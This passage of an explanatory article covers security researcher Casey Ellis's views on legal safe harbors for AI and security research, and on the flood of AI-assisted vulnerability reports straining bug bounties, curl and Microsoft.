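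Some researchers tried to get protection through copyright law by asking for a Section 1201 exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including biased and sexually explicit output. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that Ellis advised, filed comments in favour. NTIA, the federal agency that advises on telecommunications and must be consulted on these exemptions, also supported the idea.

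The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from Section 1201. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed with Perlmutter that AI research deserved attention from Congress and regulators.

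The refusal was a limited setback. disclose.io took the decision to mean that jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't violate Section 1201 in the first place. And if a company bans a researcher under its own terms, an exemption from copyright law won't restore the account, so the researcher still needs the company's permission.

### Safe harbors for AI research

The 2025 paper that Ellis co-wrote asks AI companies to give that permission. Ellis wrote in the Bugcrowd post that companies should state what outsiders may test and exempt those who stay within the limits from liability. He was especially concerned about terms that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection because, read broadly, they rule out much useful research. The recruitment study, for example, depends on sending applications automatically. With such a safe harbor, the researcher could get clear permission before starting,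 if the company's rules covered bias.

A few companies had already moved in this direction. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of an earlier proposal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. At the time, Meta and Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, which gives little protection to someone whose findings would embarrass the company.

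HackerOne, Bugcrowd's rival, launched its own version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised, not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The framework covers unintended outputs and attempts to get round safety rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists the paper by Ellis and his co-authors among the recommendations behind the framework.

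Under HackerOne's guidance, a company also shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practice. This is easier for a password flaw than for a bias test, where researchers have had much less time to settle what good practice is.

The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the recruitment firm built its chatbot on another company's model, it could authorise the study but couldn't stop the model's maker from banning the researcher. Ellis aims his proposal at the makers of general-purpose models, so it would cover such cases if they agreed to it. But agreeing would also be voluntary, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. Even HackerOne's customers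 have to opt in to the AI version, while new programmes get its ordinary security safe harbor by default.

### AI agents and Latvia's draft law

Researchers increasingly test with AI agents, which raises the question of who is responsible when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, gave a partial answer in August 2026. Amazon had won an order against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. The court lifted the order because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that "the CFAA contemplates access by a person". The ruling covers only the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, and leaves open claims for breach of contract,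 according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

*Policy Pulse* warned researchers that the ruling leaves responsibility with whoever operates the tool. (The bulletin is unsigned, so its opinions are disclose.io's and not necessarily Ellis's.) A researcher who sends an agent to break into a shop's website without permission can't blame the software. The case is harder if the agent has permission to test the shop but accesses a supplier's systems on its own, because the CFAA punishes intentional access and the researcher may not have intended that. EFF noted that the court itself remarked on how little case law there is on responsibility for AI agents.

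Latvia is considering a law that would give researchers stronger protection than a voluntary promise. In July 2026 its Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on the law, which would permit researchers to test the systems of essential services and other important organisations. According to *Policy Pulse*, under the ministry's explanatory note, organisations could not use their own terms to narrow this right.

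disclose.io objects that the draft protects research according to how it turns out. A careful researcher could send an ordinary request to a hospital's ageing server, crash it and lose all protection. The project wants the law to consider intent, and to treat harm as a sign of wrongdoing that the researcher can rebut. This seems a fair compromise, since a hospital with a crashed server has good reason to demand an explanation. The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged, and the explanatory note doesn't bind prosecutors or courts. Britain's planned reform is much narrower: *Running With Scissors* puts the number of researchers it would protect at about 300 out of 69,600.

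### When a safe harbor fails

A company's policy can't bind other companies, and disclose.io's model policy includes a warning about this. If a bank authorises a test and the researcher ends up in a payment supplier's database, the supplier can still sue. The bank has promised only to make it known that the researcher followed its rules.

"Good faith" can also be a matter of opinion. Suppose someone finds a flaw at a company with no bounty program and asks for a fee before sharing the details. The finder may consider this a reasonable charge for a week's work, while the company considers it extortion, which neither the Justice Department nor disclose.io protects. Criminals can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming to be researchers after being caught. Written rules help by replacing some of the argument about motive with facts people can check, such as how much data the person took and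 how soon they reported the flaw.

Settling such a dispute takes a lawyer, and many researchers can't afford one. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, whose board Ellis joined in March 2026, gives researchers grants to help pay for a lawyer they choose. Applicants must show financial need, and the board votes on each case. According to Ellis, the research must have aimed to identify and disclose vulnerabilities safely, so the person who tested the recruitment chatbot for bias might not qualify.

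## How does Ellis think AI is changing hackers and the handling of their reports?

Ellis thinks AI has made hackers of every level more productive, and that their reports are now overwhelming the people who have to read them. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in July 2026, he said AI helps both elite and mediocre researchers. His example of an expert was a researcher known as Chompie, who still relies on her own creativity to find vulnerabilities but gives AI the tedious work, such as building test tools. He also described newcomers whom he rates 12 out of 10 for enthusiasm and 3 out of 10 for usefulness. Most of them mean well, but AI lets them produce a convincing report whether or not the flaw it describes is real.

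Ellis says many bounty hunters were slow to take up AI and are now racing to catch up. Bugcrowd says 82% of its researchers use AI to work faster. Ellis also sees people who hack for a living becoming less altruistic because they worry about what AI will do to their income.

### Ten times as many reports

In *Needle problem?*, Ellis estimates that valid and worthless reports have both increased about tenfold, and suggests working out how this affects a programme where 80% of reports are valid. If such a programme used to get 100 reports a month, 20 of them invalid, it would now get 1,000, 200 of them invalid. The proportion of invalid reports is the same, but if each one takes an hour to disprove, the time wasted each month has risen from 20 hours to 200, or from half a working week to five weeks.

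An hour is too long for obvious junk, which Ellis says is quick to close, but 80% is generous for many programmes. Sophos, a security company with its own bounty, says the ratio of valid to invalid reports has always been fairly low. Ellis calls the arithmetic "the cheap answer" anyway, and puts more weight on the strain of making so many judgement calls.

Microsoft's figures, which Ellis relays from a conference talk by Joe Miller, show the same effect in practice. Reports rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%, but that is still 2,400 reports a month. At an hour or more each, they would occupy at least 15 full-time engineers. When Microsoft received a tenth as many reports, fewer than three engineers could have handled those with nothing to fix at an hour each, even if they made up 42% of the total.

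### Why the queues are failing

Ellis still defends the principle behind Bugcrowd's queues, that staff should almost never dismiss a real vulnerability. Rejecting a real report is worse than losing an hour on a false one, because the researcher learns not to bother next time, the flaw stays unfixed, and the next person to find it may not report it.

The principle works for individual reports, but it stops working when reports arrive faster than anyone can check them. Suppose a team can check 300 reports a month and 1,000 arrive. If every plausible report gets a careful look, 700 are still waiting at the end of the month, and at Ellis's ratio about 560 of them describe real flaws. Those flaws remain unfixed even though nobody has dismissed them. Bugcrowd experienced some of this when its own queue grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely from poor reports. Its staff called the pattern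 "sloptimism", meaning that people trusted the language model more than the evidence.

Ellis accepts some of the blame for the industry competing on volume. He says companies were selling security to customers who didn't really care about it, and that competing on volume cut their profit margins, which they made up for by selling still more. AI then arrived "with a tanker of fuel". A business that advertises how many reports it delivers has little reason to discourage weak ones, so part of the problem presumably predates language models.

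Programmes usually respond by restricting reports. Some limit AI-assisted reports or researchers with a low reputation, and others allow each person one report at a time. Ellis accepts these limits as a way to gain time, but he calls them a Band-Aid because a vulnerability is just as dangerous when a beginner finds it. Bugcrowd, where Ellis no longer has an operational role, has adopted bans for mass submitters, mandatory identity checks and submission rate limits.

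Ellis would rather give researchers better training and tools, and rethink the assumptions behind the queues. He also told Open Source Security that organisations should decide now how to sort and rank reports, because they can't count on outside help. This is good advice, but it won't clear an existing backlog quickly.

In *Agents vs. agents*, Kakavas describes an AI triage system at the software company Elastic that assesses a report for about $2 and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 reports would cost about $2,000 and produce about 150 disagreements. Staff would lose some time if most of these were weak reports that the system let through, but if most were real flaws that it rejected, Elastic would have given up the principle Ellis wants to keep.

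### What happened at curl

The best-known case is curl, a free data-transfer tool that a huge number of other products contain. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was getting reports about functions that didn't exist. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, he tried making people declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also tried bans, which people could get around with a new account, and public shaming, which worked only partly. curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

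The project resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March, and Stenberg (2026) found in *High-Quality Chaos* that both their number and quality had gone up. By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the worthless reports had practically disappeared. curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI. They were typically accurate but far too long, and AI was still bad at judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how serious it was. Stenberg added that human reporters are bad at this too.

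Ellis offers two explanations for curl's sudden switch to real reports. Models got much better at finding vulnerabilities, especially where they can read the source code, and curl stopped paying, which drove away people who only wanted money. The two changes came so close together that curl's experience alone can't separate their effects. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, described the same switch across open-source projects, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026). Curl's decision to stop paying can't explain a change that broad, so better models were probably the main cause. Payment may still matter, since Microsoft pays for reports and finds nothing to fix in about a quarter of them. But Microsoft covers far more products than curl, so the comparison is loose.

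curl's experience doesn't fit the claim that good and bad reports rise together. There the good ones multiplied and the bad ones almost vanished, and the project was still overloaded, because somebody has to deal with every real flaw. Ellis does allow for this. He told Open Source Security that separating real reports from false ones isn't enough, since a team that can't also rank the real ones will still have more than it can handle.

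### Are outside reports still worth having?

By June 2026, the curl project had decided to stop taking vulnerability reports for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but then found he no longer had an argument against it. He reasons that developers used to owe outside researchers a quick reply and public credit because the researchers gave them rare insight and kept it secret until there was a fix. Language models now offer the same insight to everybody, including attackers, so secrecy protects users less. The scarce skill is telling which findings are real. Strangers can't help with that because developers have no reason to trust their judgement, so developers might as well run the models themselves.

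Ellis calls closing a channel "ostrich risk management". Despite the pause, Stenberg says that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users.

The value of outside reports depends largely on whether outsiders find things that a developer's own models would miss. Valsorda's argument is strong for open-source code, where anyone can give the same files to the same models. It is weaker for a bank, whose most dangerous flaw may be a forgotten server that doesn't appear in any code the bank would think to scan. He may also underrate what a stranger can contribute. Stenberg says AI-assisted reports now often include working code that triggers the problem, so the developer can run it without having to trust the sender. And many open-source projects belong to one person who, as the podcast's host Josh Bressers put it, has a Sunday a quarter to spare, which doesn't leave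 time to scan the code.

### Attackers and committees

Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders because they can tolerate failure. An attacker who launches 1,000 automated exploits still has three victims if 997 fail. A defender has to get changes approved and tested, because a bad patch can stop the payroll and a clumsy attempt to contain an attack can take down a hospital. An attacker inside a large company's network can use an AI agent without asking anyone, but no large company would let that agent rewrite its firewall rules unsupervised.

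Publishing a fix for a flaw can even help attackers for a while. When the curl project releases one, the makers of every product that contains curl have to adopt it and check that nothing else has broken. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and write an exploit for products that don't have the fix yet.

Ellis also complains that AI-based defence concentrates on modern software while much of the internet runs on systems nobody has updated for years. He mentions a Windows XP machine still in use at an airport and Chinese hacking groups, such as Salt Typhoon, that hide in forgotten routers. He worries most about angry amateurs. Defenders plan around what an attacker probably wants, such as a ransom or state secrets, and they can't easily do that for teenagers who want to break something.

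Recent events support the point about caution. By November 2026, Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) take the outages as a sign that hurried patching is breaking systems.

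But some defenders are keeping up. In *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, Saxe (2026) points to Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple, which have prevented mass exploitation despite an explosion in the number of bugs found in their products. They spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on this. Ellis's account of defence by committee fits a hospital much better than it fits Google.

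Attackers also face more limits than Ellis's title suggests. Venables (2026), in *The Vulnpocalypse*, says many vulnerable organisations have escaped so far because attackers lack the resources to get to them, though he warns that this may change. A set of flaws in the web language PHP, nicknamed php2shell, shows why attacks can take so many resources. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, looked at the best exploit he could find and worked out that an attacker might have to guess among 50 common versions of the software and 1,000 possible server settings, which makes 50,000 combinations. Trying them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take nearly six days, and background traffic would force the attacker to repeat many attempts. The owner would probably notice, and attackers can fail repeatedly without consequence only while nobody is watching.

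Attackers also have to sort good material from bad. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear online when a serious vulnerability gets attention.

### "Slopdemic" or "vulnpocalypse"?

Security people use "vulnpocalypse" for the disaster they expect when AI finds vulnerabilities faster than anyone can fix them. Ellis says it has already arrived if the word just means a vast number of unfixed vulnerabilities, but that was true before AI. He reserves the word for successful exploitation on an industrial scale, with tools that almost anyone can get. In *Dichotomies* he says this hasn't happened yet. He thinks it probably will eventually, and that "breachpocalypse" would be a better name.

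Ellis thinks we now have a "slopdemic", a flood of AI-generated material with little or no value to the people who receive it. By October this was a poor description of curl, and Stenberg refuses to call accurate reports slop. Ellis's definition is broad enough that a correct report could still count as slop if nobody has time to use it, because he also says that neither attackers nor defenders have learned to turn all this information into something they can act on. That stretches the word a long way, and it blames the report when the problem is a shortage of people to fix things.

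The number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. Serious ones have risen too. Epoch AI, a research group, counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos. Saxe looked at an especially dangerous kind, which lets an attacker break into an internet-facing business system without a login or a click from the victim. These rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 between July and September 2026.

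Exploitation hasn't grown in the same way. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July that the number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, or highly likely to be, was largely flat. It attributed part of the overall rise in CVEs to people clearing backlogs and examining software they had previously ignored. In November, after a week of alarming flaws in Java, PHP and other widely used software, Decipher's *Outages, Patches, and 2Shell Hell* (2026) cited data from the monitoring company GreyNoise and said that nothing was being mass exploited.

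So Ellis was right, at least until November, that industrial exploitation hadn't arrived. Even so, Saxe finds that criminals and spies rush to exploit some bugs, while defenders patch others before anyone can exploit them. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities can miss the change Ellis fears, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against ten companies or 100,000. The number of victims would be a better test, but Ellis hasn't said how many would amount to industrial exploitation.

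### How his forecasts for 2026 turned out

Ellis's best forecast was about triage. In 2025 he told TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* that Bugcrowd was getting 500 more submissions a week but had seen no great spike in slop, though slop would probably increase. He says that year he also publicly predicted a triage crisis across the internet in 2026. The crisis came, although the quality of reports to curl and Microsoft later improved.

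Ellis's seven forecasts, published by Bugcrowd (2025) at the end of that year, don't include the crisis. He suggested in them that AI might finally make it easy for developers to write secure code, but only at companies with modern systems, while older technology stayed exposed. The success of the big cloud companies fits his view of modern systems. Venables finds that many organisations still haven't fixed vulnerabilities from previous years, which supports Ellis's view of older technology.

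Ellis also expected job losses to push more people into bug hunting. Reports did surge, but cheap AI tools are enough to explain the increase. He predicted that AI-enabled crime would look more like amateurs cobbling together malicious browser extensions than like Skynet, and in July he said he had seen a steady rise in sloppy but effective criminal campaigns, though this is his impression rather than a count. He also forecast more "cyber skirmishes" as the Chinese army approaches its centenary in August 2027, but this is so broad that events in almost any year would fit it.

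### Who understands the risk?

Ellis doesn't regard the leading American AI labs as authorities on cybersecurity, "and certainly not on cyber risk". He thinks their leaders are seeing for the first time what security workers have warned about for over 30 years. He welcomes the attention they bring to it, and he has worked with the labs.

The AI laboratories are very good at finding vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd, which has reason to play this down, credits Anthropic with reporting 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser. But a hospital can't learn from that count which of its machines to patch first, or whether it can safely switch one off to do so. Ellis has this kind of knowledge in mind when he separates risk from vulnerabilities. Exaggerated warnings also do harm. Luitjes was annoyed by AI security vendors who had told everyone to patch the PHP flaws within 15 minutes.

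Ellis describes himself as "people-pilled" rather than "AGI-pilled", meaning he bets on people rather than on an AI that can do everything they can. He expects AI to be essential to securing the internet but not sufficient, partly because people keep creating vulnerabilities in ways that better code won't prevent. For example, a developer with a perfectly secure framework may build a dangerous workaround because the framework blocks a feature the boss wants.

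Katie Moussouris, who like Ellis has built a career on human researchers, agrees that people are still needed. In TechFinitive's *Don’t panic, says Katie Moussouris*, she says many companies that laid off staff in their enthusiasm for AI are hiring again, because people are proving cheaper and better at finding vulnerabilities and judging how attackers might use them. Her account is hard to reconcile with Elastic's $2 triage or with curl, where every recent report involved AI.

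Ellis's example of the workaround explains why there will always be vulnerabilities to find, but not why a person has to find them. A model that could read the company's code and settings might spot the workaround sooner than a bounty hunter would. The case for needing people is stronger after the flaw is found. If fixing it means taking a hospital's scanners offline for a day, someone who answers to the patients has to decide whether to do it.
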